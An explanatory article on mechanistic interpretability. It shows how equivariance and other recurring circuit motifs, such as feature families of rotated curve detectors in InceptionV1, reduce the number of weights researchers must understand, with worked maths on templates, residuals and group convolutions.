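# Equivariance and other recurring motifs as a way to simplify the interpretation of neural networks

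## What equivariance and circuit motifs are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts inside a trained neural network respond to and how they combine to produce its output. Researchers work from the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part influences another. An automatic training procedure sets these numbers, and nobody records what each one is for. Even a modest image-recognition network has millions of weights, and a large language model has billions. At one minute per weight, a person working full time would need about eight years to read a million. Reading weights one at a time is therefore impractical unless many of them repeat.

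Many trained networks contain the same detector in several rotated, mirrored or recoloured versions, and the weights attached to each version are transformed in the same way. Equivariance is the mathematical term for this matching. It is one example of a circuit motif, which is any abstract pattern of connection that recurs in many places.

### From weights to circuits

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on as its activation. In many networks, a ReLU first replaces any negative total with zero. Inputs with positive weights excite the neuron, and those with negative weights inhibit it.

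Suppose an image is three pixels high and six pixels wide, with three black columns (value 0) on the left and three white columns (value 1) on the right. A neuron covers a window of three by three pixels, with weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On an all-black or all-white window, the weighted sum of the pixels is 0. On a window that runs from black on the left to white on the right, it is 3. The neuron therefore detects vertical edges whose bright side is on the right. A convolutional network applies the same nine weights at every position where the window fits. In this image there are four such positions, with activations 0, 3, 3, 0.

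"Bright on the right" is the neuron's feature, the property of the input that it represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set out a programme for studying networks at this scale, defined features as directions in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and in the simplest case it is one neuron. A later survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), counts any geometric structure in the activations as a feature, not just a direction, provided that it predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal effect on it.

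Features together with the weights that connect them form a circuit. The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image-classification network of 2014. One of its early layers contains curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a grid of five by five weights. Olah and colleagues plotted these grids. Where the early and late detectors share an orientation, strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the late neuron fires when the early one has found a matching piece of curve at each point of the arc. Where the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. The grids for a curve at a different angle show the same arrangement, turned by that angle. (The plots simplify a little: they multiply two successive sets of weights together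 and ignore the ReLU between them.)

### Groups, orbits and equivariance

A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Shifts of an image form a group, since one shift followed by another is also a shift, and any shift can be undone by an equal shift in the opposite direction. The orbit of an object is everything the group's transformations can turn it into. The orbit of an edge in an image under shifts is that edge at every possible position.

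Shift the six-pixel image one column to the right, so that it now has four black columns and two white ones. The four activations become 0, 0, 3, 3, which is the old row of activations shifted by one. Write x for the image, g for the shift and f for the function that turns an image into activations. Then

f(gx) = g f(x).

A function is equivariant if transforming its input and then computing the function gives the same result as computing the function and then transforming its output. The largest of the four activations is 3 both before and after the shift, so it is invariant, meaning that f(gx) = f(x). An invariant quantity carries no information about which transformation took place, while an equivariant one keeps that information in a predictable form. Real convolutional networks are not quite equivariant to shifts, because some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones.

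A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so a researcher needs to understand each neuron only once. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call this one of their biggest and least discussed advantages over neuroscientists. The subjects neuroscientists study have tens of thousands of translated copies of a visual neuron where a convolutional network has one. Distill, the online journal that published both essays, estimated that InceptionV1 has around 10,000 unique neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

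Rotation is the more interesting case because nothing in InceptionV1's design makes the network equivariant to it. The layer described above has ten curve detectors, spaced around the circle at roughly 36-degree steps. The relevant group, Z₁₀, consists of the ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. Let f(x) be the list of ten activations at some point of the image, (curve₁, curve₂, …, curve₁₀), and let g be the rotation by 36 degrees. If the image turns by 36 degrees about that point, the activation of curve₁ moves to curve₂, that of curve₂ to curve₃, and so on, with that of curve₁₀ moving to curve₁. So g rotates the image and moves each activation one place along the list, and f(gx) = g f(x) holds approximately. The ten detectors are an approximate orbit of a single one, which can serve as the template for the rest. A set of features in one layer that detect variants of the same thing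 is called a feature family.

The word "equivariance" covers more than families of copies. An output that gave a curve's direction as an arrow would also be equivariant, because the arrow would turn with the image, and it would not need ten separate detectors. Some families fit the definition badly. Olah and colleagues describe families with holes, where one of the expected copies is missing, and others whose variations, such as short-snouted and long-snouted dogs, do not form a group. They call these families equivariant too because they see the same general structure. This usage is reasonable in practice, but the equation then no longer guarantees anything about the missing or irregular members.

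### Circuit motifs

The idea of a motif comes from systems biology, the study of how genes, proteins or nerve cells work together as networks. In *Network motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) defined motifs as patterns of interconnection that occur significantly more often in a real network than in randomised ones. They found such patterns in networks from biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering. The gene networks of a bacterium and of yeast shared motifs, while food webs had different ones. A well-known motif in gene networks is the feedforward loop, in which gene X controls gene Y and both control gene Z. In one version, Z switches on only if the signal at X persists, so the loop filters out brief pulses. A biologist who has learned what the loop does in one network has a good first guess about what it does in others.

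Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, brought the idea to artificial networks. The essay describes a circuit motif as a recurring, abstract pattern in circuits. It names three, which Olah and colleagues had seen repeatedly in InceptionV1 and other models. The essay does not compare these models with randomised networks, as the biologists' statistical test does, so there is room for disagreement about what counts as a motif.

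The first motif is equivariance, with the curve detectors as its example. The second, "unioning over cases", comes from the part of InceptionV1 that detects dog heads. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons then respond to heads facing either way. The network could have used cruder neurons that respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced two separate pathways. In the terms defined above, the left-facing and right-facing detectors are an orbit under mirror reflection, and the neurons that combine them are invariant to it. Unioning over cases is thus a way to build invariance from equivariance, at least when the cases are transformed versions of one another.

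Unlike the other motifs, superposition makes a network harder to read. A middle layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues predict that the study of motifs may be more important in the long run than the study of individual circuits, but they expect it to need a solid base of well-understood circuits first. Three years later, Olah (2023) returned to this idea in *Interpretability Dreams*, this time for large language models. These models have millions of neurons and probably many more features, too many to inspect individually. He hoped the features would turn out to be organised into families, which would make them understandable in the way that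 a clear structure makes a large database understandable. He called the whole essay extremely speculative, and most of his examples came from vision models.

Olah and colleagues compare equivariance to inlined functions in software. When a compiler translates a program into machine code, it sometimes "inlines" a function, pasting its whole body into every place where the program uses it. An engineer who has only the machine code sees a long listing with no apparent structure. Once the engineer notices that the same block occurs in forty places, one careful reading covers all forty. Similarly, a researcher who recognises the copies in a family needs to understand their function only once.

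The comparison makes networks look somewhat more regular than they are. A compiler's copies do the same job by construction, while training produces copies that only resemble one another. One member of a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which a researcher who studies only the template will miss. The residual is the part of the weights that the template fails to reproduce, and using a template reduces the work of interpretation only to the extent that the residual is small or unimportant. Researchers also have to find the family first, which for InceptionV1 took a lot of close study of neurons.

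### Learned and built-in equivariance

The two examples, shifts and rotations, differ in where the symmetry comes from. A convolutional network has built-in equivariance to shifts because its architecture forces the weights at different positions to be equal. Engineers can extend this to rotations and other groups by requiring that, for every transformation T in the group, the weight from neuron a to neuron b equals the weight from T(a) to T(b). The weight then depends only on the relation between the two neurons, such as the angle between two curve detectors. The ordinary InceptionV1 has learned equivariance to rotation, meaning that each curve detector's weights were free to take any value, but training brought them close to obeying the rule. The difference matters a lot for interpretation because a designer can list the families of neurons that built-in symmetry will produce before training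 starts, while learned families have to be discovered.

Networks other than InceptionV1 also learn equivariance. *Equivariant Splitting* (2025), on reconstructing images from incomplete data, reports that networks without an equivariant design still became fairly equivariant, and attributes this to the training data and the architecture's general tendencies. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025), three models of molecules all learned rotational equivariance early in training, because it was easier than the main prediction task. After training, equivariance errors accounted for less than 5% of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) in two of the models, and for 0.006% in the third, whose design was nearly equivariant.

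Those percentages describe a model's outputs and don't show whether the neurons inside form orderly families. In the same three models, the internal activations respected the symmetry in different ways, or failed to. There is some mathematical reason to expect order inside as well. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant, then some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant too. The proof requires the weights to be identifiable, meaning roughly that the function determines them up to trivial rearrangements. Other mathematicians have proved identifiability for a large class of networks, and for the rest it is a conjecture. The theorem also assumes exact equivariance, while training usually produces only approximate equivariance.

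Learned equivariance may become more important, because some designers have stopped building symmetry into their networks. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) notes in a survey of current practice that exact equivariance can make a network hard to train at scale. Its prominent example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules. The developers of AlphaFold 3 found that they could do without built-in rotational symmetry and left it out for simplicity.

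### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The discussion so far assumes that researchers can identify the neurons in a family. Often they can't, because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and researchers can't tell from the weight alone which ones matter.

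The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across several neurons. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but the interference stays tolerable as long as the features that share neurons seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

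If features lie along directions that mix several neurons, the members of a feature family do too, and anyone who looks at neurons one at a time will miss the family. Olah gave this as the reason researchers had found much less of this structure in language models than in vision models.

The usual tool for recovering mixed features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ Dz. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, normally several times as many as there are neurons, and z records how strongly each one is present. In the basic version, training minimises

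‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total magnitude of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The resulting features tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons.

They also have faults that affect the search for families. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" does not fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" fires instead. A family of dictionary features can therefore have extra members, or a gap where one rotation should be, when the network itself has neither.

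## How symmetry reduces the number of weights to be understood

Suppose a researcher has found two complete feature families in successive layers, such as ten early curve detectors and ten late ones. Every early detector connects to every late one, so there are 100 weights. If both families are equivariant, many of these weights must be equal, and a short calculation shows which ones.

### Why the weights repeat

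Number the orientations from 0 to 9 in steps of 36 degrees, and count in a circle, so that 9 + 1 = 0. Let a(j) be the activation of early detector j, and W(j→i) the weight from early detector j to late detector i. For now, each weight is a single number. The total input to late detector i is

s(i) = Σⱼ W(j→i) a(j).

Now turn the image by 36 degrees. Each early activation moves one place along, so early detector j+1 has the activation a(j), and late detector i+1 receives Σⱼ W(j+1→i+1) a(j). Equivariance requires this to equal s(i), the total that late detector i received before the turn. The two sums agree for every possible set of early activations only if their coefficients agree one by one:

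W(j+1→i+1) = W(j→i).

The ReLU that follows makes no difference, because it acts on each neuron separately. The same argument works for any transformation T in a group, and gives the rule that designers impose when they build symmetry in:

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)).

Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the weight depends only on the difference d = i − j between the two orientations, so we can write it as w(d). In the table of all 100 weights, each row is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. The table is therefore a circulant matrix, with ten distinct values.

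Curves have a further symmetry, since the mirror image of an arc is an arc at another orientation. Reflecting the image about the axis of orientation 0 exchanges orientation j with −j, and the same reasoning gives w(d) = w(−d). A late curve detector therefore receives equal weights from the early detectors 36 degrees clockwise and 36 degrees anticlockwise of it. The differences 1 and 9 share a weight, as do 2 and 8, 3 and 7, and 4 and 6, while 0 and 5 each keep their own, so six values remain.

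### When each weight is a grid

In InceptionV1, the connection between two curve detectors is a grid of five by five weights, one for each relative position, so the 100 connections contain 2,500 numbers. Turning the image also turns these positions. If u is a position in the grid and R is the rotation by 36 degrees, the rule becomes

W(j+1→i+1) at Ru = W(j→i) at u.

Each grid must equal its neighbour's after a rotation, which leaves ten template grids with 250 numbers. Mirror symmetry reduces the ten grids to six. The two for equal and opposite orientations are themselves mirror-symmetric, so each has only 15 independent numbers, while the other four have 25 each. The total is 4 × 25 + 2 × 15 = 130.

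These counts are idealised because a square grid of pixels fits onto itself only after quarter turns. A 36-degree turn moves the point two pixels right of the centre to 1.62 pixels right and 1.18 pixels up, which is between pixels, and it moves the corners outside the grid. Researchers comparing two grids at this angle have to estimate values between pixels, so some of the mismatch they find comes from the pixel grid rather than from irregularity in what the network learned. Comparing detectors a quarter turn apart avoids this problem. Olah and colleagues illustrate the rule with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, which they picked for their clean weights and even spacing, so their plots show the rule at its clearest.

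### Counting the saving

The rule also covers features that the transformation leaves unchanged, for which T(a) = a. Let n be the number of transformations in the group, often written |G|. The table gives the number of templates for each of the three types of circuit that Olah and colleagues distinguish.

| Type of circuit | Connections | Templates | With ten orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant → equivariant | n | 1 | 10 → 1 |
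| Equivariant → invariant | n | 1 | 10 → 1 |
| Equivariant → equivariant | n² | n | 100 → 10 |

When an invariant feature feeds an equivariant family, the rule becomes W(a→b) = W(a→T(b)), so one grid of weights, rotated to ten orientations, gives the weights for the whole family. Each connection has to be a grid because, if it were a single number, all ten late detectors would receive the same input and could not differ in orientation. A circuit from a family to an invariant feature has the same pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged. Between two families, the weights also depend on relative orientation, so n templates remain.

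Symmetry reduces the number of weights to be understood by a factor of n in all three cases. When symmetries act together, their factors multiply. Suppose 60 colour-contrast detectors, in ten orientations and six hues, feed ten line detectors that ignore hue. The combined group has 60 transformations, so the 600 connections reduce to ten templates.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, trained an ordinary image classifier with 9.23 million parameters and a version with built-in left-right mirror symmetry. The symmetric version had 4.61 million parameters, about half as many, as expected for a symmetry group with two elements. Its accuracy was almost the same, 89.9% against 90.1%.

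Olah and colleagues hoped that the right equivariant architecture might simplify the study of early vision by another order of magnitude. Families of ten orientations would give about a tenfold reduction. At one minute per weight, reading a million weights would then take about ten months instead of eight years. Someone would still have to work out what each template does.

### Group convolution and the Fourier transform

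With the weights reduced to w(d), the input to the late family is

s(i) = Σⱼ w(i−j) a(j).

This is a convolution, the operation that gives convolutional networks their name, except that it runs around a circle of orientations instead of across an image. A group convolution extends it to any finite group. Label the members of each family by the transformations g and h that produce them from the template. Then

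s(h) = Σ_g w(g⁻¹h) a(g),

where g⁻¹h is the transformation that leads from the early feature to the late one. The formula ties the right weights together automatically. Doing this by hand is error-prone when several transformations interact: one of the writers of the equivariance essay recalls many conversations in 2012 in which researchers got the combination of rotations and shifts wrong on a whiteboard.

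Neuroscientists have long used the same structure. In the ring model, a classical model of brain circuits that represent an angle, each neuron has a preferred angle, and the strength of the connection between two neurons depends only on the difference between their preferred angles. *Shaping manifolds in equivariant recurrent neural networks* (Di Bernardo, Valente and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model's connections therefore form a circulant matrix and perform a circular convolution. This means that if the model can hold one pattern of activity steady, it can also hold every rotation of that pattern steady, so only one of them needs to be calculated.

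They simplify the model further with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of activations as a sum of waves around the circle. To see why this helps, take four late curve detectors and four early ones, 90 degrees apart. Let the weight be 1 between equal orientations, −0.5 between opposite ones and 0 between neighbours. Three kinds of wave are enough to describe any activity in the early family, and the weights multiply each by a single factor:

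- Equal activity in all four detectors, (1, 1, 1, 1), becomes half as strong.
- A wave with one peak and an opposite trough, (1, 0, −1, 0), becomes 1.5 times as strong. Its shifted version, (0, 1, 0, −1), does too.
- A wave that alternates, (1, −1, 1, −1), becomes half as strong.

The circuit doesn't turn any wave into another. It weakens whatever the four detectors have in common and strengthens the difference between a curve and its opposite. This is easier to see from the factors than from the 16 separate weights.

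In some groups the order of the transformations matters, as with rotations in three dimensions. The factors then become small matrices, but different frequencies still don't mix. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation* (Berndt and Stühmer, 2026) describes the resulting weight matrix as block-diagonal, meaning that after the Fourier transform, all its non-zero entries lie in separate blocks, one for each kind of frequency.

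The simplification applies only to the linear step. A ReLU turns the single-frequency wave (1, 0, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0), which contains every frequency equally. Fourier waves are therefore a convenient way to describe curve circuits, but individual neurons don't necessarily represent them. Some networks trained on arithmetic do learn features of this kind.

### The residual

Trained weights obey the rule only approximately. To separate the regular part from the rest, average the weights over the group:

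W̄ = (1/n) Σ_T T⁻¹WT.

Each term in the formula transforms the inputs, applies the weights and then undoes the transformation on the outputs. When the weights between two rotation families are single numbers, the formula replaces each weight with the average of the weights that share its relative orientation. When the weights are grids, the researcher rotates them to a common orientation before averaging. The residual is R = W − W̄, where W is the original weights and W̄ is the averaged weights.

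Berndt and Stühmer use this split to penalise irregular weights during training. Because W̄ and R are orthogonal, their squared sizes add up:

‖W‖² = ‖W̄‖² + ‖R‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights. No other equivariant matrix is closer to W than W̄, and the ratio ‖R‖²/‖W‖² gives the share of the weights that the template misses.

That share can be misleading. Return to the four-orientation example, but let one of the four same-orientation weights be 0.6 instead of 1:

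| | From 0° | From 90° | From 180° | From 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 0° | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| To 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| To 180° | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To 270° | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The average same-orientation weight is 0.9. The residual is −0.3 for the odd weight, 0.1 for each of the other three and 0 everywhere else. The squared norm of the residual is 0.09 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.12, compared with 4.36 for the whole matrix. The template therefore misses only about 2.8% of the squared weight norm, even though the 0-degree detector's main input is 40% weaker than that of the other three detectors.

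The difference can change whether a detector fires. Suppose each late neuron fires only when its total input exceeds 0.7. An early curve with activation 1 makes the matching late detector fire at 90, 180 and 270 degrees. At 0 degrees the total is 0.6, so the detector does not fire. With the template's weight of 0.9, all four would fire.

Such an exception is harder to notice in a larger family. With ten orientations and the same pattern of weights, one weight of 0.6 produces a residual of only 1.2%. In the family of four, averaging also obscures the exception by making the three regular weights look slightly wrong. It is more useful to say that the weight is 1 except for one detector, where it is 0.6, than to give the template of 0.9. This description takes one more number but reproduces all four weights exactly.

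Computing the residual separately for each neuron shows that the template misses about 15% of the squared incoming weights of the 0-degree detector, but 0.8% for each of the other three. A researcher who reports only the overall residual could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that all four detectors work alike.

Berndt and Stühmer also prove that the size of the residual, ‖R‖, bounds the equivariance defect, which is the difference between transforming before a layer and transforming after it. The largest defect over the group lies between ‖R‖ and 2‖R‖. In the example, ‖R‖ is 0.35 and the largest defect is 0.57. The largest defect is a maximum over rotations but an average over inputs, so it can understate an error that affects only a few images.

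Designers can make the residual small by penalizing it during training. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) proves that a strong enough penalty makes equivariant weights an attractor when a network trains on transformed copies of its data. The ordinary InceptionV1 had no such penalty, so the size of its residual has to be measured.

### Whether an equivariant network has equivariant layers

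The derivation assumed that the researcher had already found a family in each layer. It is much easier to test a whole network by transforming its input and checking the output. If the output transforms correctly, must the layers inside also obey the rule?

Bökman and Kahl show that a network can be symmetric even if its layers are not. In their simplest example, a hidden neuron receives only the first of two inputs, and its outgoing weight is 0. The network's output is always 0, so exchanging the inputs doesn't change it, even though the first layer treats them differently. The example is contrived, but trained networks can contain dead neurons, whose output is always 0. Setting the example neuron's incoming weights to 0 makes the layer symmetric without changing the network's function.

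A more realistic case arises when a feature always occurs together with its own mirror image. If every picture that contains the shape "<" also contains ">", a detector for "<" alone is enough. The network's output doesn't change when such a picture is flipped, even though the network has no mirrored pair of detectors. The derivation doesn't cover this case because it required the two sums to agree for every possible set of activations, whereas here they only need to agree for those that the data produce. Bökman and Kahl suggest that textures may work this way, since elephant skin, for example, shows the same pattern in many orientations within one photograph. A small network may do better to detect two textures in one orientation each than one texture in two orientations.

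When the layers of a ReLU network are equivariant, the symmetry can act on the hidden neurons only by renumbering them and multiplying them by positive factors. Bökman and Kahl give an elementary proof of this known result. Transformations that mix neurons are ruled out because mixing before a ReLU generally gives a different result from mixing after it. If two neurons have totals of 3 and −2, adding the totals and then applying the ReLU gives 1, while applying the ReLU first and then adding gives 3. A hidden layer in such a network therefore can't represent a curve's direction as an arrow that turns smoothly with the image, because turning an arrow mixes its coordinates. It has to use separate detectors that exchange places, which is a good reason to expect symmetry in ReLU networks to appear as families of copies.

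They also conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on data with mirror symmetry end up close to networks with the symmetry built in. If one network starts with mirrored versions of another's filters and trains on mirrored versions of the same images in the same order, it ends up as the other's mirror image, apart from small effects of the pixel grid. Training was equally likely to produce either network. Entezari and colleagues conjectured earlier that most networks trained in the same way become interchangeable once their neurons are renumbered, so averaging their weights doesn't reduce accuracy. If that is true of a network and its mirror image, each filter must be nearly symmetric or have a mirrored partner. This conclusion assumes that the renumbering pairs neurons off, which can fail when several filters are almost identical.

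To test the conjecture, Bökman and Kahl averaged each trained network with its renumbered mirror image and measured the relative loss of accuracy. For an ordinary classifier of small images, trained on flipped copies as well as originals, the loss was 4.0%. Adding a penalty for changing its answer when the image was flipped reduced this to 0.19%, close to the 0.09% for networks with built-in symmetry. For ResNet50, a larger network trained on photographs, averaging lowered accuracy by 4.4 or 2.9 percentage points under two standard training recipes, compared with 20 points in earlier work that merged two separately trained copies. Four versions that learned without labels had larger relative losses, of 8% to 17%, although their training also rewarded insensitivity to flips. The conjecture thus has good support where training strongly enforces the symmetry and mixed support elsewhere.

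Shahverdi and colleagues made a similar argument rigorous in a 2026 theorem. If we transform an equivariant network's input and undo the transformation at its output, the function stays the same. We can build the transformation into the first layer's weights and its reversal into the last layer's, which gives a second set of weights for the same function. If the weights are identifiable, the two sets differ only by a rearrangement of the neurons in each hidden layer. That rearrangement is how the transformation acts on the layer, so every layer is equivariant. Inactive neurons, like the one in the counterexample, may first need their leftover weights set to 0.

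Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks with some smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), but have only partial results for deep ReLU networks. Shahverdi and colleagues list Grillo and Montúfar's *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) among these partial results. Proving that a network design admits identifiable weights does not show whether training finds such weights, and equivariant weights are a special case.

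One obstacle is the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. A pair of neurons with opposite weights can use it to pass a signal through as if the ReLU were absent, and the signal can then transform in ways that no renumbering of the neurons describes. Shahverdi and colleagues saw this effect in small networks they trained to reproduce images, with a penalty that encouraged mirror equivariance only in the output. They measured how well a linear map could predict a layer's response to a mirrored image from its response to the original. After the first layer, the typical relative error was 2.9% with tanh but 40% with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that satisfies the same identity. After the next set of weights, which can recombine the opposed pairs, the GELU network's error fell to 11%. A researcher who looked for mirrored partners only in that network's first layer would have missed much of the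 symmetry.

Even where identifiability holds, the theorem doesn't show which families a network will have or whether training will find them. It also doesn't cover skip connections, the shortcuts around layers that most modern networks contain. Because it assumes exact equivariance, it doesn't bound how irregular the layers of a roughly equivariant network can be. Berndt and Stühmer do have an inequality for approximate symmetry, but it shows only that small residuals in every layer guarantee a small error in the whole network, not the converse.

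Even a very simple network can have nearly symmetric outputs without having nearly symmetric weights. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 0.001 ReLU(x₁). For most inputs, exchanging x₁ and x₂ barely changes the output. But the second neuron receives only x₁, so the symmetric template misses half of that neuron's squared incoming weights.

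## Symmetric feature families found by hand in InceptionV1

In 2020 and 2021 a small group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and published their results in a series of short articles called the Circuits thread. They found examples of symmetry in many separate investigations, though they had not set out to look for it, and Olah and colleagues collected these examples in their essay on equivariance. Distill presented the thread as early-stage exploratory research, which is fair because the evidence consists mostly of close observation of selected neurons, with a few experiments.

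### How the researchers identified neurons

A weight is hard to interpret until the neurons it connects are understood, so the researchers began with single neurons. For each one, they collected dataset examples, the training images that activated it most strongly. They also used feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, producing a synthetic image that the neuron responds to strongly.

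Dataset examples and visualisation each make up for a weakness of the other. Photographs contain many things at once, so dataset examples alone can mislead. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) discusses a neuron whose dataset examples show dogs' heads. The neuron might instead detect snouts, or a texture of fur that grows only on heads. The visualisation supported the interpretation that it detects heads, because the image contained eyes, snout and fur in roughly their proper arrangement. Such an image starts as noise and is changed only to increase the neuron's activation, so it gives evidence about what causes the neuron to activate. But one optimised image may show only one of several things that excite a neuron, so the researchers also generated batches of images with an extra term that rewarded variety.

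The researchers then checked their interpretation against the weights, which had played no part in forming it. If a neuron detects circles, it should receive excitation from curve detectors in the right places, and later neurons whose features involve circles should use its output. To test a suspected rotation family, the researchers could also rotate the images that excite one member and see whether other members fired instead. They applied this test thoroughly to a few families, above all the curve detectors. For many others, they judged by eye that the visualisations or the grids of weights looked like transformed copies of one another.

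### The kinds of family

Rotation families are especially common in the early layers. Their size depends on the symmetry of the pattern they detect. A curve must turn 360 degrees before it looks the same again, while a straight line needs only 180 and some hatched textures only 90. At steps of 36 degrees, there are therefore ten distinct curve detectors but only five line detectors.

InceptionV1 has circle detectors of many sizes, but the small ones are in early layers and the large ones in later layers, so they don't form a family in the strict sense of features in one layer. Sizes also don't wrap around as angles do, so enlarging an image moves the response to bigger circle detectors until there are no bigger ones. A researcher can still reuse the template, because the pattern of weights that assembles small curves into a small circle appears again two layers later, where large curves form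 a large circle.

Hues form a colour wheel, so moving through them eventually leads back to the starting hue. The typical hue family consists of centre-surround detectors, which respond to one hue in the centre of their receptive field and the opposite hue around it. The researchers found these detectors as far as the seventh or eighth layer.

Hue and rotation interact in colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Let c(h, θ) be the detector for hue h on the side facing direction θ and hue h + 180° on the far side. If h is red and θ points right, the detector responds to red on the right and cyan on the left. Shifting both hues by 180 degrees gives cyan on the right and red on the left. Turning the original pattern by 180 degrees gives exactly the same result, so

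c(h + 180°, θ) = c(h, θ + 180°).

Multiplying the number of hues by the number of orientations therefore counts every detector twice. Six evenly spaced hues and ten orientations give 30 distinct detectors, not 60. A researcher who overlooked this would conclude that half the family was missing.

Left-right reflection produces families of only two features, such as dog snouts that point left or right, or S-shaped curves and their mirror images. An S rotated 180 degrees is still an S, and no rotation turns it into its mirror image.

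Some families fit the definition more loosely. Besides the short-snouted and long-snouted dogs mentioned earlier, InceptionV1 has human and dog versions of one feature, and a network trained to recognise places has units that vary with camera perspective. No simple operation on the pixels turns every short-snouted dog into a long-snouted one, and it isn't clear what applying one twice would mean. The weights of two such neurons may still resemble each other, but a researcher has to check each pair instead of deducing one neuron's weights from the other's.

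### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives the clearest account of how a network creates a rotation family, for a feature that the researchers had not expected to find. It describes fifteen neurons in the fourth layer that respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth or coarse patterns on the other. "Frequency" here means spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness varies across the image. Many of the dataset examples that activate these neurons show a sharp, textured object, such as the head of a hummingbird or the lattice of a microphone, in front of a blurred background. Others show a change of texture within a single object, such as the brushed metal and shiny screen of a music player, so the neurons don't only detect the boundaries of objects.

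The researchers tested the interpretation by drawing artificial patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. They varied each pattern's orientation and the ratio between its two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered all 360 degrees.

A network could build such a family in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already have an orientation, or it could arrange neurons with no orientation differently in space for each detector. The weights show that InceptionV1 mainly uses the second method. All the detectors get their strongest third-layer inputs from the same two clusters of neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one to coarse textures. The fine-texture cluster excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the coarse-texture cluster does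 the reverse.

For example, a detector could have a three by three grid of weights for its fine-texture input, with +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. Its coarse-texture input would have the same grid with the signs reversed. If the left of the window is fine and the right is coarse, each input contributes 3, for a total of 6. If the whole window has one texture, the contributions cancel and the total is 0. If the left is coarse and the right is fine, the total is −6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Rotating both grids gives a detector for another orientation from the same inputs, which makes this an invariant→equivariant circuit.

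The researchers confirmed the two clusters with a matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simple patterns. For an earlier neuron a, a detector i and a position u in the grid, it gives

W(a→i) at u ≈ p(a) Sᵢ(u) + q(a) Tᵢ(u).

The nonnegative numbers p(a) and q(a) measure how strongly neuron a belongs to each cluster. The grids Sᵢ and Tᵢ show where each cluster excites or inhibits detector i. Tᵢ is close to −Sᵢ, and the grids for different detectors are close to rotations of one another. To a good approximation, the two lists of memberships and a single grid therefore describe the connections to the whole family.

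One possible objection to this evidence is that InceptionV1 passes the signal between these two layers through a narrow set of channels, which would tend to make the weights factorise neatly whatever the neurons detect. The researchers recognised this and found similar pairs of factors in other networks without this bottleneck. They also tested the factors on images with a single frequency throughout. The responses varied with the frequency but little with the orientation of the pattern, as they should if the explanation is correct.

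At least one input differs from the kind that the explanation assumes. Neuron 181 in the third layer responds to contrasts of texture and already has an orientation. If the network used that orientation, the neuron's weights to a matching high-low detector should form a positive stripe down the middle, where the texture changes. Instead, the weights look like those of an ordinary fine-texture neuron, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall, so the template still describes this connection fairly well.

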